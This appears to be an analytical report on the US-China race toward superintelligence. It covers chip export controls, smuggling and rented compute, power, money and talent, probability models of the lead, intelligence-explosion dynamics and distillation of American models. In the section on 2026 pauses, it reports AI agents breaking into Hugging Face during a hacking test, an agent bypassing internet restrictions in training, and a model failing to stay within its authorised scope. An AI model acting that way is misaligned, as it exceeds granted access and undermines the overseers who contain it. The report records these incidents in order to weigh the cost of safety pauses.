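An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending something abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, sets performance limits for AI chips. Anyone sending a chip above the limit to China needs a licence, which BIS has usually refused. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including the Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have added controls of their own.

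The United States introduced the chip controls in 2022, and the gap between Chinese and American models seems to have shrunk over the next three years. Nobody knows how fast China would have caught up without the controls, so the shrinking gap doesn't show whether they worked. Stockpiles also delay the effect. In 2026, Huawei was still using Samsung memory from before the controls on high-bandwidth memory, so those controls may only now be starting to hurt.

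DeepSeek's failure with R2 is more direct evidence, because it shows a leading Chinese company losing time when it had to use domestic chips. A study reported in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* also found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Blackwell sales to China. If the study is right, the controls don't fully keep banned chips from Chinese developers, but those developers still value the chips enough to go to some trouble for them.

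### The H200 reversal

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip than any Huawei makes but now two generations behind Nvidia's best. BIS began to consider applications case by case in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government charged a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. The think tank Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow up to a million chips.

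According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 chips each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the latest quarter and had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why the shipments had stopped.

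The reported figures are hard to reconcile. At $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips, each chip would be $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price of an H200. Nvidia may not have booked most of the sales in that quarter, or the reported number of chips in Hong Kong may be too high. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so if the number is right, Beijing was keeping out computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

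### Smuggling and renting

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. The range is wide because the evidence comes mainly from indictments and news reports. Trade data gives some support, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

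Chinese companies could rent advanced chips more easily than they could buy them. A BIS rule from October 2023 banned sales of the chips to Chinese companies in third countries, but it didn't expressly mention selling those companies time on chips that others owned. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips, as data centres there served customers in China.

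BIS moved to stop this on 16 November 2026. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. BIS measures a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million, or about 758 H100s. That is less than 1 per cent of the Horinger data centre, so the rule should cover any cluster big enough to train a frontier model.

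The rule also covers chips already in place, and operators with Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sellers must also get licences for most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS still has to find out who is really using a data centre, and Chinese companies can hide behind intermediaries.

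Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is about 4.6 to 6.5 times what Nvidia would earn from a year of licensed sales to China at the latest quarter's rate. Some of the lost sales would be to customers with no link to China, but the forecast suggests that renting had become a much bigger source of compute than legal imports. Kress expected no loss of revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips.

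### Do the controls preserve the lead?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November, argued for years that the United States should sell chips to China. He said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write software for those chips and keep buying them, and the revenue pays for better chips. If Washington cuts them off, they will buy from Huawei instead.

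They also take their expertise with them, and this may be the better argument. Nvidia's software is good partly because the leading AI companies push it to its limits and report what breaks. Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies could do the same for Huawei, and that export controls are pushing them to do more of their work on Huawei's chips. Chinese chips now have more than 40 per cent of China's AI chip market, up from almost nothing before 2023, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. But foreign rivals can barely enter that market, so the growing share is weak evidence that the chips are competitive.

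The Institute for Progress (IFP) replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to take over the market, because controls on chip-making machines limit its production. IFP also expected Beijing to create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington did. The H200s stuck in Hong Kong support that prediction, but they also weaken the case that stopping legal sales deprives China of much compute, since Beijing had already turned most of the chips away.

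But Beijing could change its mind, and the quantities would then matter. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

Chip scarcity has probably made Chinese laboratories better. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) quotes the technology specialist Alvin Graylin as saying that chip curbs had forced them to be "more creative and efficient". But Chinese companies publish many of their models, so American laboratories can study their techniques and use them on many more chips.

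Controls on chipmaking machines have a large effect, and China would be trying to build its own machines even without them, since its latest five-year plan makes self-reliance in chips a priority. Controls on chips involve more of a tradeoff, because they reduce the compute available to Chinese laboratories now but give Huawei customers who may make it stronger later. The chip controls therefore look better the sooner superintelligence arrives.

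### Taiwan

American companies design the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks two steps that run through TSMC: making the processors and joining them to their memory. Chipmakers have begun to build advanced factories in the United States, but replacing what Taiwan does would take years.

A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it would cut off most of America's supply of new AI chips. China would lose less of its AI supply, since the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has its factories on the mainland. But Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to semiconductor supply shocks. That figure covers every industry that uses chips, from cars to appliances, so China's economy could suffer more than America's even if its AI companies suffered less.

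The United States would also keep the chips it already had. If Nvidia's production stopped and Huawei continued to make a million H100-equivalents a year, Huawei would need 23 years to match what Nvidia made in 2026 alone. At the optimistic 2030 rate, it would need less than two years. So a blockade soon would leave America ahead for years, but one in the 2030s might not. Both calculations assume that SMIC could still get spare parts and chemicals from abroad. Japan is a leading supplier of those chemicals and would probably stop selling them during a war.

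### Electricity

China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States added 54, according to SAN, a news site rather than an energy agency. Capacity is the most that plants can produce, and most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their maximum. The gap in electricity actually generated is therefore smaller than ten to one, but still very large.

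Chips limit China's AI companies today more than electricity does. At Horinger, each H100-equivalent uses about 2.1 kilowatts. At that rate, Huawei's entire 2026 output needs less than 2 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the generating capacity China added in a year. More electricity would do almost nothing for these companies except lower the cost of running inefficient chips.

America is much closer to the limit of its electricity supply. If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips needs 2 kilowatts including cooling, and 72 per cent of them go to the United States, the American share would need about 8.5 gigawatts. If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and chips become 50 per cent more efficient each year, the power needed for each year's new chips would grow by two-thirds a year. In three to four years it would pass 54 gigawatts, the total generating capacity the United States added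 in 2025.

Power could become the limit sooner, because homes and factories also need new capacity and a data centre can wait a long time for a grid connection. It could become the limit later if chips improve faster. Nvidia claims its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. American companies can build their own gas plants or put data centres abroad, but much of the equipment they need comes from China. JPMorganChase says Chinese manufacturers dominate the production of transformers, switchgear and batteries.

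### Money and people

American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to *US vs China*, a website that takes the figures from Stanford's AI Index. These figures leave out state funding, which matters more in China, and understate what big companies spend from their own profits. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

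The American companies get money from customers as well as investors. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Extra money would also do less for a Chinese company, because it can't legally buy the best chips at any price.

Money is probably the American advantage that could shrink fastest. Investors are paying for productivity gains that have yet to appear in national statistics, and a fall in share prices could halt a data centre project much sooner than China could open a new chip factory. In July Graylin predicted a correction within three to 12 months. A worldwide slump would hurt Chinese companies too, but they depend less on investors' optimism.

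China trains a large share of the world's best AI researchers, but the United States has long employed more of them than any other country, an advantage that depends on researchers continuing to come. SAN, citing Stanford, reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent fall in 2025 alone. For every 100 who came in 2017, these figures imply that 55 came in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so about half of the decline happened in 2025.

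One year's fall in arrivals may not continue, and it doesn't necessarily mean America has fewer researchers, since most of those already there have stayed. But China is offering high salaries to bring Chinese-born researchers home, and new graduates can't replace the experience of those who leave.

### Two years or ten

If superintelligence were two years away, the chips already in data centres or on order would matter most, along with the money to run them and the researchers already at work. New power stations and students starting their training now wouldn't be ready in time to make much difference. China couldn't build enough chips of its own by late 2028, so its best hope of more compute would be to buy, rent or smuggle American ones. Washington's enforcement of its chip controls could then matter more than the quality of Huawei's engineering.

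Over ten years, today's chips would become nearly worthless, and the ability to make and power new ones would matter most. America and its allies would start with a big advantage in chip-making machines. But JPMorganChase's analysts rule out a serious Chinese competitor to ASML for only about the first ten years, so one could appear soon afterwards. Ten years would also be long enough for a crisis over Taiwan to occur, and for new researchers to train and choose a country. If China had competitive machines by then and was still adding power several times as fast as the United States, it could have more AI compute.

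## Whether a lead of months would last until superintelligence

America's lead of about half a year improves its odds of reaching superintelligence first, but research projects often run more than six months late. Either country could also run into an unexpected obstacle or find a shortcut. How much the lead helps depends on how uncertain the arrival dates are and on whether surprises affect both countries or only one.

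### From a lead to a probability

Suppose the leader is expected to reach superintelligence 8 months before the follower, and each arrival date has a standard deviation of 12 months, so each has about a two-thirds chance of falling within 12 months of its expected date. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

If both dates follow bell curves, the gap between them usually does too. It averages 8 months, and its standard deviation is

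s = 12 × √(2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two dates. A correlation of 0 means that they are independent, and 1 means that every delay affects both sides equally. The leader is first with probability Φ(8/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average.

If the dates are independent, s is about 17 months and the leader is first 68 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 0.8, s falls to 7.6 months and the chance rises to 85 per cent. The results also change with the size of the lead and the uncertainty of the dates:

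| Standard deviation of each date | Correlation | Leader first, 4-month lead | Leader first, 8-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0 | 59% | 68% |
| 12 months | 0.8 | 70% | 85% |
| 36 months | 0 | 53% | 56% |
| 36 months | 0.8 | 57% | 64% |

The correlation matters because delays that affect both countries, such as superintelligence turning out to be harder than everyone thought, can't change their order. The follower can get ahead only through surprises that affect one side, such as a failed training run, a lost supply of chips or the departure of important researchers. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, each side's own surprises have a standard deviation of only 5.4 months.

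The main reason to expect a high correlation is that both countries use similar methods. Their companies train similar kinds of models and read many of the same papers. If those methods can't produce superintelligence, both countries will stop making progress at about the same point.

A new method that only one side knows would break the correlation. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. A lead of that length made little difference then, but it could decide who is first in the last year before superintelligence.

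Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that superintelligence depends on a method of this sort, and that if it does, each side is equally likely to find the method and win. The leader's chance of winning then falls from 85 per cent to 77 per cent. If the chance that such a method is needed is one in two, it falls to 68 per cent. American companies are probably more likely than Chinese ones to find such a method, because they have more chips to test ideas on. But building the best models with today's methods may not help much with finding a different one, and Chinese companies have a stronger incentive to look for methods that need few chips.

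### How long the lead must last

In late October 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than AGI, in September 2027 and the first general AI in November 2030. In June, their estimate for the first general AI had been February 2033. Since the estimate moved by more than two years in four months, a standard deviation of 12 months is probably too small, and the lower half of the table is more realistic.

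Other groups expect AGI later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed people who work in that field. Their median best guess was 2032, and the median respondent was 90 per cent confident that AGI would arrive by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Both of these medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

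There are fewer forecasts for superintelligence. Metaculus users expect it 28 months after weakly general AI, with a range of about 8 to 117 months. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before Metaculus' date for the first general AI. Superintelligence can't sensibly come before general AI, so at least one of the forecasts is off. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent.

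The American lead may have to last for three years or for more than 20. A six-month lead can last that long if American companies keep improving as fast as their rivals.

A lead of months is also much safer if the step from weakly general AI to superintelligence is quick, as it would be in an intelligence explosion. Suppose China starts that step six months after America. If America takes eight and a half months, China has to go about three and a half times as fast to arrive at the same time. If America takes 28 months, China has to go 27 per cent faster. If America takes 117 months, 5 per cent faster is enough.

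### How a lead could compound

An intelligence explosion would also make each month of lead matter more. Toby Ord of Oxford University warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI systems that improve AI would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

In one of Ord's examples, an AI system's capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent and so on, so that after t months it has multiplied by roughly e^(0.05t²). If two developers follow this curve six months apart, the leader's system is about six times as capable as the follower's after the leader's first six months. After 12 months it is about 220 times as capable, although the follower is still six months behind. With steady growth of 10 per cent a month, the ratio would have stayed at 1.8.

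It is hard to say what "220 times as capable" would mean in practice. Ord points out that there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. But the gap also triples over those six months on a logarithmic scale, so the widening doesn't depend on choosing a scale that exaggerates it.

In this example the follower reaches every level the leader does, six months later, so compounding makes the leader's advantage larger but doesn't make the leader more likely to finish first. The leader becomes more likely to finish first only if its better AI speeds up its research by more than the follower's AI speeds up the follower's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate this effect.

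Their model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, and they may also make further improvements easier or harder to find. They produce more capable AI as well, which helps to find the next improvements. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. Progress keeps accelerating, without more researchers or chips, if

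a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. If the total is below 1, growth gradually slows unless something else is added.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI research to reach self-sustaining acceleration, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make it at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. On these figures, AI research has not reached the threshold but could soon.

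Even a 9 per cent gain in research productivity per point should help the leader. American models have been gaining about 14 points a year, so a six-month lead is about seven points, which would make the leader's research about 1.8 times as productive as the follower's (1.09^7 ≈ 1.83). At 15 per cent per point, it would be 2.7 times as productive. This advantage and America's much larger stock of chips should be lengthening the lead, yet the measured gap has been roughly steady. The estimate may be too high, since it relies on engineers' own reports of how much faster they work, and Chinese researchers can also use some American models. Or the follower may have an advantage that offsets the leader's.

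Anthropic's figures suggest that the boost is still limited. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. These findings are compatible, because if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The 26 per cent figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

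### Software, chips and factories

Whether America could keep its lead in an intelligence explosion depends partly on what AI is improving. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes an explosion in which AI improves only software, one in which it also improves chip design, and a "full-stack" explosion, in which it speeds up chip production as well.

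They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. It would require no new factories, so it could be over before a rival had time to respond, and who could take part would depend largely on the chips already in data centres. This is the most favourable case for the United States.

A full-stack explosion would start more slowly and involve many countries and industries. Its speed would depend on factories, machine tools and power stations, so China could use its industrial strength to catch up. America would still have better chip-making technology through its allies, but it couldn't complete the whole process at home.

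### What limits the leader's advantage

AI research may get harder as the easier improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. If better AI only makes up for the extra difficulty, the leader's progress doesn't accelerate.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose that training a model has two stages that use the same amount of compute, and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them. The total halves, but it can't fall further until AI improves the other stage too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a halving equals about seven and a half months of normal progress. A gain of that size would roughly double the American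 lead if an American company made it, or erase the lead if a Chinese company did.

The same process might produce AI that is superb at optimising algorithms but mediocre at other things. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow and broad capabilities. Software can easily check improvements to code but not judgement in strategy or business, so progress in coding could accelerate without leading to superintelligence. In that case, a lead in AI that does AI research would be a smaller advantage than it seemed.

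Computing power could also be a bottleneck, because testing the ideas that AI proposes takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. If AI proposes ten times as many good ideas but the company only has enough chips to test as many as before, progress won't be ten times as fast. A shortage of compute would slow an intelligence explosion everywhere, but it would slow China more, so it partly protects the American lead.

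Ord adds a limit that economists' models often leave out, which he calls the generation time. It is the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build. It is seconds if the improvement comes from rewriting the software around a model and months if it comes from designing a better way to train one, and it could be decades if it requires replacing today's most advanced chip-printing machines.

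In a simple model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years. At that moment, a follower six months behind would be only eight times as fast as when it started.

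Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is very unlikely, since experiments and training take some time. Once the generation time stops falling, he expects growth to settle into a very fast but steady exponential and eventually level off. If capability doubled every month during the steady phase, a six-month lag would mean a constant 64-fold gap. When the leader levelled off, the follower would begin to close the gap and could reach the same plateau six months later.

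Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also expect a large but limited acceleration. If superintelligence lies below the level where the acceleration ends, the leader still reaches it first, but its enormous advantage may not last much longer than its original lead. If superintelligence lies above that level, the acceleration ends before anyone reaches it, and the race continues at closer to its old speed.

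### The follower's cheaper path

A follower knows what works, so it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. It can also train on the leader's outputs or steal its work. Even a follower that copies no particular company benefits as the cost of reaching a given capability falls.

This may explain why China is about two years behind in chips but only half a year behind in models. If each year its stock of chips grows 2.5-fold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, its effective compute grows 7.5-fold. Starting with about a seventh of America's compute, it would reach America's present level in about 12 months. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the compute needed falls to a tenth each year, which would reduce the time to about seven months. That is close to the measured gap, before counting any distillation, theft or rented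 chips. The calculation assumes that China gets better algorithms as quickly as America does and that both countries use similar shares of their chips for frontier AI.

These savings can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it. The follower has less left to copy as it catches up, and at the front it has to make its own mistakes. To reach superintelligence first, it needs some other advantage late in the race, such as a new method, rapid progress in one skill, or a leader that stops. We might expect a steady gap of about half a year if copying the leader is easy but overtaking it is hard.

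The balance could shift toward the leader if American companies stopped releasing their best models and publishing their methods. A rival would then have less to learn from, just when better AI was speeding up the leader's research. But secrecy might also slow the leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which sharing improvements between organisations makes progress self-amplifying across the field, though no organisation could achieve this alone. If the real world works this way, an American company that cut itself off might lose the benefit of that self-amplifying progress.

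In the same model, progress can start to amplify itself before anyone can see it speed up. Neither government could then use published test scores to rule out that the other country's companies had already reached that point.

### Forecasts of who will be first

Forecasters usually ask which company will be first, and they ask about AGI more often than superintelligence. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6 per cent chance, OpenAI 21.2 per cent and Anthropic 18.2 per cent. These three American companies total 74 per cent, but the full American share must be higher, because the remaining 26 per cent covers all other developers, including American ones.

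Only 61 people took part, though The Information reported that two markets on Manifold, where people bet play money, also favoured Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. By July 2026, however, Google was behind the leading Chinese companies on one index of AI capabilities. It could recover, but its fall shows how much the ranking can change in eight months.

Another small market, Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*, is about which country will first have annual economic growth above 30 per cent because of AI. Traders gave the United States a 38 per cent chance and China 22 per cent, or about 63 to 37 if one of those two is first. A country could build superintelligence first but reach that growth later than a rival that put it to use sooner. Few people traded, so the prices are weak evidence even about growth.

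Professional analysts have mostly avoided giving odds. Recorded Future judged in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) that China was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030. The report covers the whole AI industry, including funding, talent and adoption, and is now more than a year old. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collected public forecasts on geopolitics and technology, has closed.

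In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives no odds that China will get AGI first. But it takes the possibility seriously enough to recommend that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if that happens.

Experts also disagree about whether frontier AI development will stay concentrated enough to be described as a two-country race. Brandt and Segal surveyed 362 people between April and June 2026 for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Forty-six per cent expected the ability to build frontier AI in 2035 to remain concentrated among a few actors, and 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens. Only 10 per cent chose a position near the middle. Most of the respondents were in North America, and more of them specialised in international relations than in AI. Brandt and Segal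 did not ask them who would be first, but if the majority is right, the United States will have to stay ahead of many rivals besides China.

### What the 2026 pauses cost

American companies voluntarily gave up some time in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause lasted two weeks and covered work to prepare the company's latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

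On 20 September an agent bypassed internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and uses that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

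Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes narrower pauses, in which the company halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

If all American work stopped for two weeks while China continued, an 8-month lead would fall to 7.5 months. In the example with a standard deviation of 12 months and a correlation of 0.8, America's chance of being first would drop from 85 to 84 per cent. A four-month stop would reduce it to 70 per cent, and an eight-month stop to 50 per cent. At the present pace, a pause of a few weeks would therefore have little effect, but a pause of half a year would use up most of the lead.

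The real pauses probably caused less delay than these figures suggest. They covered only some kinds of work at some companies, and researchers could still analyse results, write code and plan the next run. When OpenAI stopped training, Anthropic and Google could continue, so the country lost less time than the company did. China also gains less from an American pause if its progress depends partly on copying American models.

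Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra didn't directly reduce America's lead in building AI, because OpenAI still had the model. It delayed revenue and wider use, but it also left rivals with one less model to learn from.

A pause during an intelligence explosion could sacrifice much more progress. If progress were ten times its normal speed, a two-week pause would give up about five months of ordinary progress. A rival that had reached the same speed could close much of the gap in that time, while one still moving at the old speed would gain only two weeks of ordinary progress. Whether to slow down also depends on how much safer it would make the result.

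## How a rival could acquire American advances

A rival could acquire American advances by reading published research, downloading open-weight models, training on the outputs of closed ones, hiring people who know the methods, or stealing files. Most of these routes would probably leave it months behind. Stealing the weights of a finished model could cut the gap to weeks, although the rival would have only what the American company already had.

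### Published research and open models

Rivals acquired the most important American advance so far legally and for free, when researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. Nearly all of today's leading language models, including the Chinese ones, use this design. American companies now publish much less about their best methods, but once they sell a product, everyone knows that what it does is possible. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1, but DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later.

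Publishing a model's weights gives rivals the model the same day, which ends any American lead in it. The United States loses little this way at present, because American companies keep their best models closed. It would lose a great deal if a company published a model without realising how capable it was.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, discards the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the good ones. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the teacher answered question x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

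L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gave a 50 per cent chance adds 0.69 to the total, and one to which it gave 90 per cent adds only 0.11. The total is therefore low when the student would have written nearly the same thing.

AI companies routinely distill their own models, training a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model to make a cheaper version. They can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every other token it could have produced, which teaches the student more. An outsider usually gets only the text.

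A model learns more from another model's reasoning than from its final answers alone. In one experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open-weight model solved under 1 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems before training. It solved 3 per cent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on reasoning from American models. Some of that gain may come from learning how to set out an answer. On harder competition problems, training on the reasoning raised its score to only 12 to 16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for questions and answers alone.

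A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. A student trained this way isn't limited to copying the teacher, because an answer can get a high grade even if the teacher wouldn't have written it.

### The accusations

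In that February report, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee, according to Just Security.

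The most prominent accusation came on 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model and had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Chinese embassy called his comments "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence and to Kimi K3's own technical innovations.

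Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied sarcastically that Fable had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so his company must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Anthropic had first released Fable 5 in June, before the government made it withdraw the model. Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mainly on Fable's answers, though it could still have added some of them late in training.

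In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, went further. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". It says Beijing probably knew about the campaigns. Some details are odd, however. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

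Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

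Some evidence comes from the models' own output. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its responses, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to name the company behind a piece of AI writing. The best models correctly identified the company for 98 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's.

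Both findings could have innocent explanations. The web is now full of AI writing, so a model can pick up Claude's habits even if its developer never queried Claude. The models acting as judges may also have defaulted to a famous name when they couldn't identify a style. Even so, Anthropic's account records also suggest that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, so it probably did. It is much less clear how much those outputs contributed to Kimi K3.

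Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges could be useful even though they contain far less data than a frontier model trains on. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 7 billion, compared with many trillions for a frontier model. Developers use this sort of data late in training, when a small amount can have a large effect. Reuters describes a Shanghai project that selected only about 5,000 of o1's answers to improve a model from Alibaba.

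### How close a distilled model can get

A student tends to learn a teacher's style more easily than its judgement. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a very small model learned to summarise text from larger ones. Its progress was the share of the gap that training had closed:

(trained student − untrained student) / (teacher − untrained student).

The student model closed 92 per cent of the gap with its teacher in the length of its summaries, but only 12 per cent in their faithfulness to the source. It appeared to surpass its teacher on one measure, but that was because the set of correct answers was unbalanced.

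Larger student models can probably learn more. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed student models part of a correct solution and tested whether they could finish it. A model with 0.6 billion weights succeeded 71 per cent of the time, and one with 4 billion succeeded 92 per cent. Kimi K3 is 700 times larger than the 4-billion-weight model, so experiments on small models may be weak evidence about its limits.

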